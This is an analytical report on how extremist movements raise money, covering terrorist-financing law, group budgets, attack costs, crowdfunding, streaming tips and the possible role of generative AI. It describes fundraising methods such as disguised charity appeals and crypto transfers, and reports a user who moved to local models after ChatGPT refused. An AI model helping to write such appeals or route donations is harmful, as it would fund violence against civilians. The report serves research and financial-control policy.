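# AI-assisted fundraising by extremist movements and the limits of financial controls

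## What counts as extremist fundraising, and when is it terrorist financing?

Extremist fundraising is the collection of money by or for an extremist movement, meaning a group or loose network that promotes violence, or the denial of other people's rights, for a political or religious cause. The term applies whether or not any state has banned the movement. Extremist movements include jihadist organisations such as Islamic State and al-Qaida, as well as far-right, far-left, separatist and anti-government groups. Supporters donate, pay membership fees, buy merchandise and tip online broadcasters. Some movements also get money from fraud, theft and extortion. Generative AI, which produces text, images or speech on request, could make some of this easier, and the financial controls governments have built since the late 1990s were not designed with it in mind.

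Terrorist financing is a crime defined in international law, and much extremist fundraising falls outside that definition. Banks must report suspected terrorist financing, and police can arrest people for it. States can do much less about lawful fundraising for an extremist cause, and the companies that host the appeals and process the payments make most of the decisions about whether to allow it.

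No single kind of movement dominates the online part of the problem. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Governments that contributed to FATF's *Detecting and Disrupting Terrorist Financing Activity* (2026) named the terrorist threats that use social media, messaging apps and streaming platforms to raise or move money. Individual terrorists and small cells made up 30% of the answers, ethnically or racially motivated groups and individuals 26%, large international networks 25%, and unaffiliated regional or domestic groups 19%. These percentages are based on which threats officials reported and don't measure the sums involved.

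### The crime

The legal definition of terrorist financing comes from the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1999. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by "unlawfully and wilfully" providing or collecting funds for certain violent acts. Some of these acts are offences under earlier treaties, such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing. The article also covers any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else taking no active part in an armed conflict, when its purpose is to intimidate a population or to force a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting.

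Paying or collecting money is a crime only if the person intends it for such an act, or knows that someone will use it for one, "in full or in part". Someone who collects for a bombing commits the offence even if the money never reaches an attacker or the bombing never happens. Trying to collect and failing is also an offence. Accomplices and organisers are liable too. Article 6 rules out any political, ideological or religious justification. Article 3 leaves most purely domestic cases, in which a citizen acts in their own country, to that country's law.

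The Convention defines funds as "assets of every kind", however acquired, and expressly includes electronic and digital documents of ownership. Wages and welfare benefits can therefore count, just as stolen cash can. This is the main difference from money laundering, in which criminals disguise where illegally obtained money came from. A terrorist financier may start with legally obtained money and need to disguise only where it is going, so an investigator who looks for a crime behind the deposit may find none.

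FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) defines terrorist financing more broadly, as the financing of terrorist acts, individual terrorists or terrorist organisations. Under this definition, contributing to a terrorist organisation's rent counts even if nobody is planning an attack. Governments and the UN settle many such cases in advance by designation, the formal listing of a group or person as terrorist. Designation makes funding them illegal and freezes their assets, but the lists differ from country to country.

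### Lawful money for extremist causes

An extremist movement that no government has designated is often acting legally when it raises money for leaflets, court costs or a leader's salary. In Britain, for example, the government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or overturn parliamentary democracy. It also says that the law protects a belief "regardless of its substance", and that lawful debate, protest and campaigning are not extremism. As JURIST's *UK government releases new definition of 'extremism'* (2024) explained, officials must avoid a group that meets the definition, but the group does not become criminal, as a terrorist group would. A minister, Lord Hanson, called the definition "statutory" in February 2026 but then said he had misspoken, according to the transcript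 in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate* (2026). It is government policy with no statute behind it, and it does not stop a group from asking its supporters for money.

Germany can cut off a party's state funding without banning the party. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court excluded Die Heimat, a small far-right party, from state funding, ruling that it was working to abolish the democratic order, according to JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party* (2024). The much larger Alternative for Germany (AfD) has received millions in public funds while intelligence agencies investigated it for suspected extremism, according to DW's *Germany's AfD receives millions in public funding* (2026). The domestic intelligence agency later classed the AfD as "confirmed right-wing extremist". In February 2026 a Cologne court ordered the agency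 to stop using that label until a final ruling on whether it is legal, according to *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026).

Extremist labels will always be open to dispute. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes definitions of extremism as "inevitably subjective". Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of state threat legislation, objected that ministers would now label groups by "ministerial decree" alone, and The Conversation's *Michael Gove's extremism definition* took up his criticism. A payment company that closed accounts because of such a label would be relying on a minister's judgement that a court may never have tested.

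Of all extremist movements, the far right probably has the most lawful funding. FATF's *Ethnically or Racially Motivated Terrorism Financing*, from 2021, found that extreme right-wing groups get most of their funding from legal sources such as donations, membership fees and commercial activities, and that few countries had designated them. In its 2025 update, FATF similarly wrote that these actors have more options than others to raise funds "through lawful and overt means". A gift to one of these groups can be a crime in one country and legal in another. A lawful gift can also become terrorist financing if the recipient later decides to spend part of it on an attack.

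### One donation, from appeal to recipient

FATF divides the handling of terrorist money into raising, storing, moving and spending. Suppose a movement's supporter publishes a post asking for help for families in a war zone. The supporter raises money when a reader abroad follows the link and gives €25 by card. The supporter stores it in an account with other small gifts, then moves it some weeks later by sending the total to a contact in a third country. The contact withdraws the money and spends it on food, a phone, printing or a weapon.

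Each transfer needs a payment rail, a system that carries money from payer to recipient. Payment rails include card networks, bank transfers and blockchains, which are the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Cryptocurrency transfers may use stablecoins, which are pegged to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it, which nobody can do with bitcoin itself. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has described the rules that the United States and the European Union have drawn up for these companies.

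The card payment in the example is compatible with several legal outcomes. A reader who honestly believed the money was for the families has committed no offence under the Convention, because they neither intended nor knew that it would fund an attack. The organiser has committed an offence if any of the €25 was meant for an attack, even if the contact spent it on blankets. If the movement is undesignated and the money was only for printing, there may be no terrorist financing.

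Banks and other regulated firms must look for and report suspected crime. When the organiser opened the account, the bank had to carry out identity and background checks, known as customer checks or KYC ("know your customer"). The bank's software and staff then search the account's payments for patterns linked to crime (transaction monitoring). If the bank suspects a crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the financial intelligence unit, the national office that analyses these reports and passes useful ones to the police.

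### Where AI comes in

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train it on vast quantities of text by making it predict the next fragment, until it can write, translate and converse on almost any subject. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the model produces a reply. Most people use an LLM through the developer's own service, where the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and can ban abusive accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing their prompts or being able to ban them.

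*Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a February 2026 briefing for RUSI by Middlebury Institute professor Blazakis, separates direct from indirect misuse of these models. Direct misuse means using them to make or spread appeals for money, such as by writing the post in the example, translating it for another diaspora, or inventing grateful beneficiaries. Indirect misuse means using them to earn money for a movement through fraud or cyber theft, or to move and hide money it already has. The boundary can blur, since a false charity appeal is also a fraud. It counts as direct because it asks for donations, whereas a romance scam that funds a movement is indirect.

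The distinction affects detection. Direct use produces an appeal that somebody has to publish, so moderators and researchers have at least a chance of finding it. A scammer who asks a model for a love letter in fluent Indonesian has no reason to mention a movement to the model or the victim, so the AI developer may recognise the scam and never learn that its profits paid for extremism.

Blazakis based the briefing mostly on published literature, with a small test of how leading models answered blunt requests. Blazakis says that confirmed public examples of direct use are limited, and calls AI "an evolution rather than a revolution" in illicit finance. Much of the briefing therefore concerns what movements could do, and these forecasts should be kept separate from observed cases. The briefing is part of RUSI's *Project CRAAFT*, a NATO-funded programme that aims, among other things, to widen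 the study of terrorist financing to include extremist movements, which suggests that the two subjects have only recently been studied together.

### Who sees what

Suppose the organiser in the example had used a commercial chatbot to write the post. The AI developer would have the prompt and the draft, but could not tell from them whether anyone published the text or gave money in response. The platform would have the post and records of which account published it and who shared it. The payment firm would have names, dates and an amount of €25, but very likely nothing about the appeal that prompted the gift. The financial intelligence unit would have only what regulated firms chose to report.

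Evidence of how this works comes mainly from ordinary fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers wrote advertisements with ChatGPT and paid to place them on social media. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men who responded to Telegram, a messaging app, where staff pressed them for growing payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers had typed into its models, which suggested they were targeting hundreds of men at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure without records from Telegram, the banks and the wallet companies.

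After a refusal, the developer may also lose sight of the user's activity entirely. The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found that the wider effort also used AI models running on local machines. Although this case involved political manipulation, a fundraiser could switch models in the same way.

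According to FATF, social media companies generally leave payments to outside firms that plug into their apps and focus their enforcement on removing terrorist content, while their means of detecting terrorist financing are still developing. Fundraisers often begin on a large public platform and then move to encrypted chats to exchange payment details, where the original platform can no longer follow them. Fewer than 30% of the governments that contributed to FATF's study cover the financing risks of these platforms in their national risk assessments.

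Companies can connect some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that were writing messages for another romance scam and shared its findings with others in the industry. Meta, the owner of Facebook, then investigated and concluded that the activity appeared to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. That exchange connected prompts with social media accounts. FATF also wants authorities to connect financial transactions with online behaviour and content. It urges governments to create legal frameworks under which platforms, financial firms and officials can share data, but does not include AI developers in that list. Even with a complete record of prompts, posts and payments, investigators would still have to prove what the organiser intended the money for, because under the Convention that intention is what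 makes the fundraising a crime.

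## How much money do these movements raise, and how much do they need?

A €25 donation could buy everything a lone attacker with a knife needs, but it would make little difference to an organisation that governs towns and pays fighters. Published budgets for terrorist organisations reach up to almost $2 billion a year, while most of the attacks that researchers have costed came to less than $10,000.

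### Organisations that hold territory or pay members

Islamic State became the world's richest terrorist group by capturing land. In *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing* (2017), Peter Neumann of King's College London cited a study that put the group's budget at $1.9 billion in 2014, up from less than $500 million a year earlier. About 90% of the 2014 money came from newly seized territory, where the group looted banks, collected taxes and fines, and sold oil. The capture of Mosul alone probably brought in between $500 million and $1 billion. The group also took on the costs of a state, including wages for judges, teachers and street cleaners. By 2016 its budget had fallen below $1 billion, mainly because it had lost much of its territory and a US-led coalition had bombed its oil facilities and cash stores.

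Even for the best-studied group, the figures are imprecise. Neumann gives a budget of up to $1.7 billion for 2015, while CNAS's *Following the Money* (2017), a primer from an American think tank, gives $2 billion. The $300 million difference is ten times al-Qaida's estimated annual budget of about $30 million before September 2001.

Affiliates of Islamic State and al-Qaida still get most of their money from the people around them. The latest report by the UN Monitoring Team, a group of experts that reports to the Security Council committee sanctioning both organisations, covers the six months to 9 June 2026. According to a summary from Chu Hai College in Hong Kong, *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), the affiliates relied heavily on local extortion and taxation and gave priority to kidnapping for ransom. They also made growing use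 of cryptocurrency and of hawala, an informal system in which brokers pay out money on trust. In March, the committee added two Iraqis allegedly associated with Islamic State's finances to its sanctions list, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

The UN Monitoring Team's *Thirty-seventh report* (2026), reviewed in Insight Monitor's *Innovation at the Margins, but Continuity at the Core* (2026), gives more detail on individual groups. JNIM, which fights in the Sahel, is the second-richest al-Qaida affiliate, after al-Shabaab in Somalia. It taxes gold mining, charges road tolls, steals livestock and collects zakat, the alms that Islam requires, at extortionate rates where villagers resist. It also used one large ransom to increase its capabilities. Islamic State's Somali branch can no longer collect money in Bosasso and other key places,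 and has been drawing on its remaining funds.

Generative AI can do little to raise income such as road tolls, which don't depend on persuasion. Persuasion matters more to al-Qaida's branch in Yemen, which asks for money on Telegram, and to Islamic State Khorasan (ISIS-K), the Afghanistan-based branch, which has used the war in Gaza to attract donors. ISIS-K's online income is also easier to lose. The group lost access to about $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, when several people were arrested.

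### Small cells and lone attackers

In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used court documents and press reports to study 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She chose the best-documented of the 110 cells known to have planned attacks in that period.

Thirty of the 40 plots cost less than $10,000, including three that the authorities disrupted before the plotters had spent anything. Only three cost more than $20,000, one of them the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people. These estimates are on the low side because Oftedal left out the plotters' food and rent, and for foiled plots she counted only what the plotters had already spent.

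Nineteen of the cells (47%) funded themselves entirely, and about 90% raised at least some of their own money. The most common source of funds was members' wages, welfare payments and savings. Neumann later cited the study as finding that over 90% of the cells were "self-funded", but that is true only if "self-funded" includes cells that also had outside help.

Donations made little difference to these cells. Only eight received anything from charities, fundraising or individual supporters, and all eight had other income. Members of one cell in Birmingham collected more than £13,000 on the streets during Ramadan using a charity's buckets, kept most of it, and then lost £9,000 trading currencies.

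Plotters can run short of cash even when an attack is cheap. In almost a third of the cases, Oftedal found explicit references to a cell lacking money or a member in financial trouble. In a phone call that investigators intercepted, a man sent to Sarajevo for weapons and explosives told friends in Denmark that "the problem is we need more money". A few thousand dollars from an online appeal could have mattered to a cell like his. But Oftedal warns that some plotters may have claimed to be short of money as an excuse.

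Lone attackers can need even less. Neumann listed attacks with vehicles, knives and an axe between 2014 and 2017 and found that none had cost more than $300, which was the price of renting the truck that a man used to kill 86 people in Nice. Attacks with guns and explosives tend to cost more. Jessica Davis's *New Technologies but Old Methods in Terrorism Financing* (2020) describes how the San Bernardino attackers borrowed $28,500 from an online lender days before their attack in California in 2015. They set some of it aside for their child and spent the rest on ammunition and parts for 12 pipe bombs.

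Much less is known about what far-right attackers spend. FATF (2025) noted that preparations for ethnically, racially or politically motivated attacks involve small sums that investigators can rarely see. Oftedal's percentages describe jihadists before 2014 and may not hold for other movements.

### The Crocus City Hall payment

On 22 March 2024, four ISIS-K gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. According to GNET, about $2,000 in cryptocurrency partly financed the attack, and investigators traced the money only afterwards. Asia Business Daily reported that the head of Russia's financial monitoring service also said cryptocurrency had helped pay for the attack.

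Investigators traced $2,000 in cryptocurrency, but it is unclear what the money was for. *Telegram Groups Hold the Secrets of ISIS-K's Cryptocurrency Wallet* (2024), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, reports that someone withdrew $2,525 from a wallet linked to ISIS-K immediately after the attack, which matched a sum that one of the suspects had mentioned. If this was the payment that investigators traced, it may have been a reward, since the gunmen could not have used it to prepare. The suspects were speaking in Russian custody, so their statements may be unreliable. The attack as a whole probably cost more than $2,000, because that figure excludes the help the attackers received from rental and social networks in their diaspora, which the Jamestown Foundation described in its account of the trial.

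ISIS-K has handled far larger sums. In July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned 134 of its cryptocurrency addresses, which were linked to $2 million, according to TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions 134 ISKP Cryptocurrency Addresses Tied to USD 2 Million* (2026). TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, says it identified funds connected with the Moscow attack within hours, soon enough to help investigators but too late to prevent the killings.

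### Why the totals are unreliable

Cryptocurrency income is hard to attribute because blockchains record addresses without their owners' names, even though anyone can read most of them. Most published totals are based on estimates from companies such as TRM, Elliptic and Chainalysis, which sell software that links addresses to people and groups. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but not always in making the totals look large, since they sell to cryptocurrency businesses as well as to police.

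Some errors make the totals too low. TRM explains in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that it often learns who controls a wallet only after an arrest, a court case or new sanctions, and then revises its figures for earlier years upwards. An apparent rise from one year to the next may therefore partly reflect better detection. TRM also leaves out the proceeds of crimes that began in ordinary money, such as a bank transfer that a fraudster takes from a victim and later converts to cryptocurrency.

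Other errors make the totals far too high, and the most important is counting all the money an intermediary receives. Suppose a money changer in Gaza uses one wallet for hundreds of customers, one of whom is raising funds for a militant group. If an analyst labels the wallet as terrorist and adds up everything it received, the total will include other people's wages and family remittances. Chainalysis gave an example of an intermediary that had handled $82 million, of which only about $450,000 had a known link to a terrorist wallet, according to ForkLog's *Chainalysis flags error in counting terrorism-linked cryptocurrencies*. Counting the full $82 million would have overstated the traceable terrorist money about 180 times, and Blockworks' *'No evidence' Hamas raised millions in crypto, Elliptic says* quotes Chainalysis as warning that "to the untrained eye" it might all look like terrorist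 fundraising.

A similar mistake reached the US Congress in October 2023. Three days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal used data from Elliptic to report that cryptocurrency wallets which Israeli officials had linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an ally of Hamas, received as much as $93 million between August 2021 and June 2023. A week later, 105 members of Congress wrote to the White House and the Treasury asking for a plan to stop such financing (Fortune, 2023).

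Elliptic objected publicly on 25 October, saying there was "no evidence" for the way people were using its figures, according to DL News' *Elliptic disavows WSJ report on Hamas' crypto fundraising cited by Elizabeth Warren*. The Block's *Elliptic says scale of crypto-based terrorism funding is being misrepresented* (2023) quotes its statement that the sums such groups had raised in cryptocurrency remained "tiny compared to other funding sources". Elliptic gave the example of an appeal by Gaza Now, a pro-Hamas news outlet, which had raised only $21,000 since the attack, much of it later frozen.

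Elliptic shared some of the blame. One of the Journal's reporters pointed out that a July post on Elliptic's site had described Israeli seizures of "crypto wallets worth $94 million linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad", according to CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023). Elliptic also reworded a chart in its earlier post, Fortune reported. The Journal then partly corrected its article, saying that Islamic Jihad and the Lebanese group Hezbollah may have exchanged up to $12 million, according to Coinlive. This smaller figure covers transfers between the two groups, so it does not measure how much either raised from donors.

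### Are attacks too cheap for financial controls to stop?

Neumann argued in 2017 that the "war on terrorist financing" had failed. No recent attack in Europe had cost more than $30,000, so banks trying to catch the next one would have to investigate millions of payments under $1,000, usually without knowing whose names to look for. Larger organisations kept much of their money in cash or earned it in places where few people had bank accounts. In 2015 governments worldwide had frozen less than $60 million in terrorist assets, a small fraction of Islamic State's budget that year. Neumann found "no evidence" that financial controls had ever thwarted a terrorist campaign, and he wanted governments to put more effort into policing, diplomacy and military action.

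Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer, who had both worked on terrorist financing at the US Treasury, replied that Neumann was measuring the wrong thing. They wrote that financial controls will never bankrupt terrorists, but that shutting a group out of the banks makes it raise and move money in costlier, less reliable and riskier ways, such as sending couriers with cash. They quoted al-Qaida's finance chief, who complained in 2007 that hundreds of volunteers for suicide attacks "can't find the funds to equip themselves". In a separate reply to Neumann, Danielle Camner Lindholm and Celina Realuyo pointed out that terrorist organisations also have to pay for recruitment, training, weapons and propaganda. Levitt and Bauer also argued that payment records are valuable because they reveal networks. In 2003, for instance, transactions between an al-Qaida suspect and an unknown person in Southeast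 Asia helped the US government find the man believed to have planned the Bali bombings.

Some of their examples are weaker than others. They wrote that British authorities helped stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners by tracking money that a charity had sent under cover of earthquake relief. Oftedal confirms that financial tracking aided the investigation, but reports that an official inquiry into a charity where one of the plotters worked could neither prove nor disprove that it had funded terrorism. Neumann responded to his critics by asking whether their cases were typical and pointing out that none of them had offered systematic data. A defence of financial controls later published in Lawfare argued that counting seized assets reveals little about whether the controls work. That is a fair objection to Neumann's $60 million comparison, but it doesn't provide the systematic data he said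 was missing.

Oftedal's findings partly support both sides. None of the five pre-2001 cells she studied was entirely self-financed, compared with 61% of those from 2008 to 2013. Tighter controls may have cut off money from abroad, as Levitt and Bauer would expect, but she had too few cases to show more than a correlation. However, 53% of the self-financed cells carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of those that had outside support. Self-financed cells were usually smaller, with simpler plans and no financial ties to known terrorists, so controls that pushed cells to finance themselves may also have made them harder to find.

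Neumann and his critics would expect different effects if AI raised income only modestly. If AI-written appeals increased donations by a fifth, a figure chosen for illustration, the Gaza Now appeal would have brought in about $4,200 more, as much as many of the plots in Oftedal's study cost. On Neumann's view, this would barely change the risk of an attack, since most cells can get that much from wages or petty crime, and no bank could reliably identify the extra gifts. The exceptions would be cells held back by a lack of money.

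If organisations have the running costs that Lindholm and Realuyo described, the effect of extra money depends more on whether it keeps coming. A dependable extra few thousand dollars a month would make little difference to JNIM, but a group that lives on donations could use it to pay a propagandist or support members in hiding. By Levitt and Bauer's argument, more donations would also leave more payment records, which could lead investigators to other supporters. Those records would be less useful if AI helped a movement earn money through fraud instead, because they would lead to victims who had never heard of the movement.

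## How do crowdfunding, creator payments and merchandise bring in money?

An extremist movement that cannot collect taxes or ransoms has to rely on voluntary payments. Online, it can ask for donations, earn tips and subscriptions by entertaining an audience, or sell clothes, music and tickets. Some of the people who pay do not know that they are funding the movement.

### Crowdfunding

Crowdfunding means collecting money from many people, usually online and in small amounts. Some campaigns offer investors shares or interest, but every case that governments submitted for FATF's *Crowdfunding for Terrorism Financing* (2023) involved donations. In 2025 FATF still considered donations the form of crowdfunding that terrorists were most likely to abuse, according to The National's *Most countries have major deficiencies in investigating terrorism finance, new report says* (2025). An organiser can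 set up a page on a crowdfunding site, which uses a payment company to process donations, or post payment details on social media and collect the money directly. More than six million campaigns ran worldwide in 2022. FATF could not establish how much terrorist financing comes from crowdfunding.

How openly a group asks for money depends largely on whether it is legal. FATF's *Ethnically or Racially Motivated Terrorist Financing* (2021) found that supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaida often have to disguise their campaigns, as help for refugees, for instance, because an honest appeal would alert the crowdfunding site or the authorities. Far-right groups that no government has designated as terrorist often say openly that the money is for them.

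In June 2026, FATF described false humanitarian appeals among other methods. These appeals often target diasporas and ask for very small gifts. Organisers time them to wars, humanitarian crises and political upheavals, when people are keen to help, and try to collect the money before anyone intervenes. Some first build trust within a community, using its own language, before the usual move to private chats. FATF mentions "AI-enabled amplification" as one way to spread such material, but its public report contains no examples or sums. The case studies are kept on a secure platform for public authorities, so outsiders cannot judge how common each method is (FATF, 2026).

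From 2019, Khalilullah Yousuf of Toronto ran four online fundraising drives, claiming the money was for Palestinians in Gaza or for Muslim religious events, according to Global News' *Toronto ISIS financier pleads guilty*. He sent the money to Islamic State supporters abroad, first through Western Union and MoneyGram and later in bitcoin. They sent back photographs of weapons, ammunition and an Islamic State flag to show how they were using the money. In May 2025 Yousuf pleaded guilty to terrorist financing and to participating in a terrorist group. The court sentenced him to 12 years in prison, less time already served, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *12-year Sentence for Terrorism-related Offences* (2025).

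Yousuf admitted raising over $15,000 on GoFundMe, the largest mainstream crowdfunding site, and sending over $35,000 in total, according to *Canadian pleads guilty to terrorism charges* (2025), a statement from the RCMP, Canada's federal police. Even if he sent everything he raised on GoFundMe, it made up less than half of the total. Some of the rest came from unemployment insurance and Covid-19 emergency benefits. The offences ran from September 2019 to December 2022, so the GoFundMe campaigns brought in an average of roughly $400 a month.

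The RCMP nevertheless called this the largest terrorist-financing scheme in Canadian history. The researcher Jessica Davis told Global News that it led to the country's first terrorist-financing conviction involving crowdfunding, and only its third of any kind. There are too few convictions to tell whether Yousuf's income was typical. Davis added that financiers often combine payment methods, as Yousuf did, in case they lose one. Her briefing *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks*, based on 1,150 records, found that digital assets increasingly supplement cash, banks and money-transfer firms without replacing them.

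Some networks raise large sums from few donors. In France, 63 people gave €250,000 over ten months to help female members of Islamic State escape from detention camps in north-east Syria. They gave almost €4,000 each on average, which suggests that many of them knew whom they were helping. Organisers advertised on social networks and encrypted apps but also had collection points where people could give in person, according to FATF. A suspicious activity report from an electronic-money company started the investigation, and in June 2022 a court sentenced eight people to between three and nine years in prison.

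Crowdfunding can also be a small part of a larger fundraising operation. French authorities examined a charity in the Paris area whose three board members they had already flagged for close ties to radical Islamists. In 18 months the charity collected about €1 million through international payment services, €700,000 in cheques and €200,000 in cash. Another €40,000, about 2% of the total, came from crowdfunding and money-collection sites. When FATF published the case, legal proceedings were still under way and it was unclear whether the charity had spent any of the money on its stated purposes.

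Far-right campaigns are easier to count because their organisers are more open about them. In 2023 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an analysis of 324 extremist campaigns on ten sites. They raised more than $6.2 million between 2016 and 2022, TIME reported. At least 230 of the campaigns ran on GiveSendGo, a Christian crowdfunding site, and raised $5.4 million, or 86% of the total. Campaigns averaged about $23,000 on GiveSendGo and $9,000 elsewhere. The ADL found that some donations paid directly for attacks or violent events and others for propaganda and lawyers. Two groups involved in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, raised at least $879,600 after prosecutors brought charges of seditious conspiracy.

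Jacob Wells, a co-founder of GiveSendGo, told TIME that the ADL had not defined "extremist" and that people facing charges over the Capitol attack were innocent until proven guilty. His point about defendants affects how to interpret the total, because money for lawyers does not pay for violence, though it may free up other funds. GiveSendGo also has a financial interest in hosting campaigns that other sites reject. TIME's analysis of leaked data found that GiveSendGo had received at least $2.6 million in voluntary tips from more than 8,000 fundraisers of all kinds since July 2017.

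Before the Capitol attack, some people used mainstream sites to pay for their trips to Washington. One GoFundMe campaign for travel raised $21,548 from nearly 300 donors, according to *Funding Hate* (2021), published by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil rights group. Crowdfunding can also pay for larger projects. In 2017 the Identitarian Movement Austria, a far-right group, raised money online to rent a ship, planning to intercept migrants crossing the Mediterranean and take them back to the ports they had left. The group's leader also received more than €1,500 from the man who later attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, according to FATF. That payment mattered more as evidence of a connection to the attacker than as income.

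A single person can sometimes raise more than an organised group. In 2025 a white woman in Minnesota collected over $750,000 on GiveSendGo after admitting in a video that she had used a racial slur against a five-year-old Black child, according to The Guardian's *Go viral for racist behavior, receive $750,000* (2025). That is about an eighth of what the 324 campaigns the ADL counted raised in seven years. She was not raising money for a movement, but the sum suggests how much a sympathetic audience can donate when an incident attracts enough attention.

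Other far-right groups ask supporters to pay them directly instead of through a crowdfunding site. Denmark's financial intelligence unit studied three such groups in 2020 and found that the largest, a neo-Nazi organisation that had published its bank details, got most of its money from donations. A typical donor gave between $16 and $80 in a month, and several gave every month. More cautious groups share payment details only after donors contact them by encrypted email, or accept transfers only from the countries where they operate. FATF thought these groups might deliberately settle for less money to keep their transactions hidden.

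### Tips, subscriptions and games

Creator payments are the tips, subscriptions, virtual gifts and shares of advertising revenue that a platform passes to people who post content. Payers are usually fans who know what the broadcaster believes and are paying partly for the show. On DLive, a small livestreaming site, viewers bought an internal currency called lemons through Apple's app store, with Amazon Pay or with cryptocurrency. When they gave lemons to a broadcaster, DLive kept 25% and the broadcaster could exchange the rest for money. The viewer's bank would probably have seen a purchase from Apple or Amazon that didn't identify the broadcaster.

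DLive published a ledger of these transactions, so researchers could measure what extremists earned. In *Monetizing Propaganda*, Squire (2021) used the ledger to follow 119 accounts from April 2020 to February 2021. They belonged to 55 far-right streamers, 20 large donors, and 44 other far-right people and organisations that had barely broadcast on the site. The 55 streamers withdrew about $830,000.

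Five of the streamers took 47% of that money. Nick Fuentes, an American white nationalist, withdrew the most, about $94,000, and another 22 streamers each withdrew more than $10,000. The remaining 32 withdrew about $71,000 in total, or roughly $2,200 each over almost ten months.

A small number of donors also provided much of the money. Viewers gave a single lemon, worth 1.2 cents, about 350,000 times, but those gifts totaled only about $4,200. The 1,653 gifts of 10,000 lemons totaled almost $200,000 before DLive's fee. One donor spent about $90,000 on lemons and mainly supported two streamers, who ranked second and fifth by withdrawals. Squire found that people who gave a streamer at least $120 tended to support only one or two streamers at that level. A streamer could therefore lose much of their income if one fan lost interest.

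Streamers also had to keep broadcasting to bring in donations. Fuentes received about $114,000 in donations after DLive's fee, 97% of it from Monday to Friday, when he normally went on air. His average daily donations rose from $272 in April 2020 to almost $600 by the end of the year, as he promoted false claims that the US presidential election had been stolen. One programme on the subject earned him $3,396. In January 2021, after the Capitol attack, DLive suspended him for inciting violence, and the ledger shows about $30,000 leaving his account in transactions marked as suspensions.

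These figures come from a hand-picked sample on one lightly moderated site during an unusual American election, so they cannot be scaled up to larger platforms such as YouTube, but they are a useful check on press estimates. In 2021 FATF repeated media reports that channels in DLive's top 100 had earned between $150,000 and $550,000 in 2020, and that many top earners promoted white supremacist and conspiracy themes. Even Fuentes, the highest earner in Squire's sample, would have reached only the bottom of that range, and only if the estimates counted donations before DLive's fee.

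Streamers may also earn money in several places at once. According to FATF, Australia's financial intelligence unit examined 104 far-right and other extremist channels on BitChute, a video site. Of these, 31 took tips through BitChute, 49 linked to Patreon, where supporters pay subscriptions, and 19 linked to a site similar to Patreon. Tipping tools can also be separate from the site that hosts the video. *Gaming sites are still letting streamers profit from hate* (D'Anastasio, 2021) reported that dozens of far-right and white supremacist figures had made money through Streamlabs and StreamElements, two companies that provide financial services to streamers.

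Recent official warnings describe more of these methods but do not measure them. FATF wrote in 2026 that terrorists and their sympathisers earn money from livestreams, pooled donations and payments based on audience engagement. Some also buy advertisements or use bots and fake accounts to reach more people. When a platform combines many viewers' payments into one payout, investigators have more trouble tracing the money's source, and the recipient can build up funds that look like ordinary earnings.

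Video games have similar payment systems. Players buy an in-game currency, spend it on items such as character outfits, and in some games trade items with each other. *Gaming the system* (Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund, 2026), an article published by the UN's crime research institute, describes how criminals can buy game currency with illicit funds and then sell it for cash. This disguises money they already have. To bring in new money, an extremist would have to persuade other players to pay, or earn or steal something worth selling. GNET reported in 2025 that thieves were taking over players' accounts and reselling the currency and items in them.

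Evidence that extremists raise money through games has grown but remains thin. In 2024, Lawfare's *Video Games Might Matter for Terrorist Financing* found little evidence that terrorists used games to raise, transfer or launder funds. According to The Free Press Journal's *New Age Terror Finance*, FATF later wrote that Islamic State operatives had "reportedly" converted in-game currencies into ordinary money and used it for terrorist activities. In *Virtual Threats*, Saiz (2025) analysed documented cases of fundraising through gaming platforms and related sites. So some extremists have probably made money this way, but none of these publications shows that it is a major source of income. Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund describe extremists' use of blockchain collectibles as an experiment that has yet to produce results.

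### Merchandise, events and memberships

Sales are harder to distinguish from ordinary business because the customer gets something in return. Someone who buys a record or a concert ticket may pay by card or in cash, and to the seller's bank the takings look like those of a small shop or an event promoter. The customers are mostly sympathisers, and the seller doesn't need to tell them what the profits are for.

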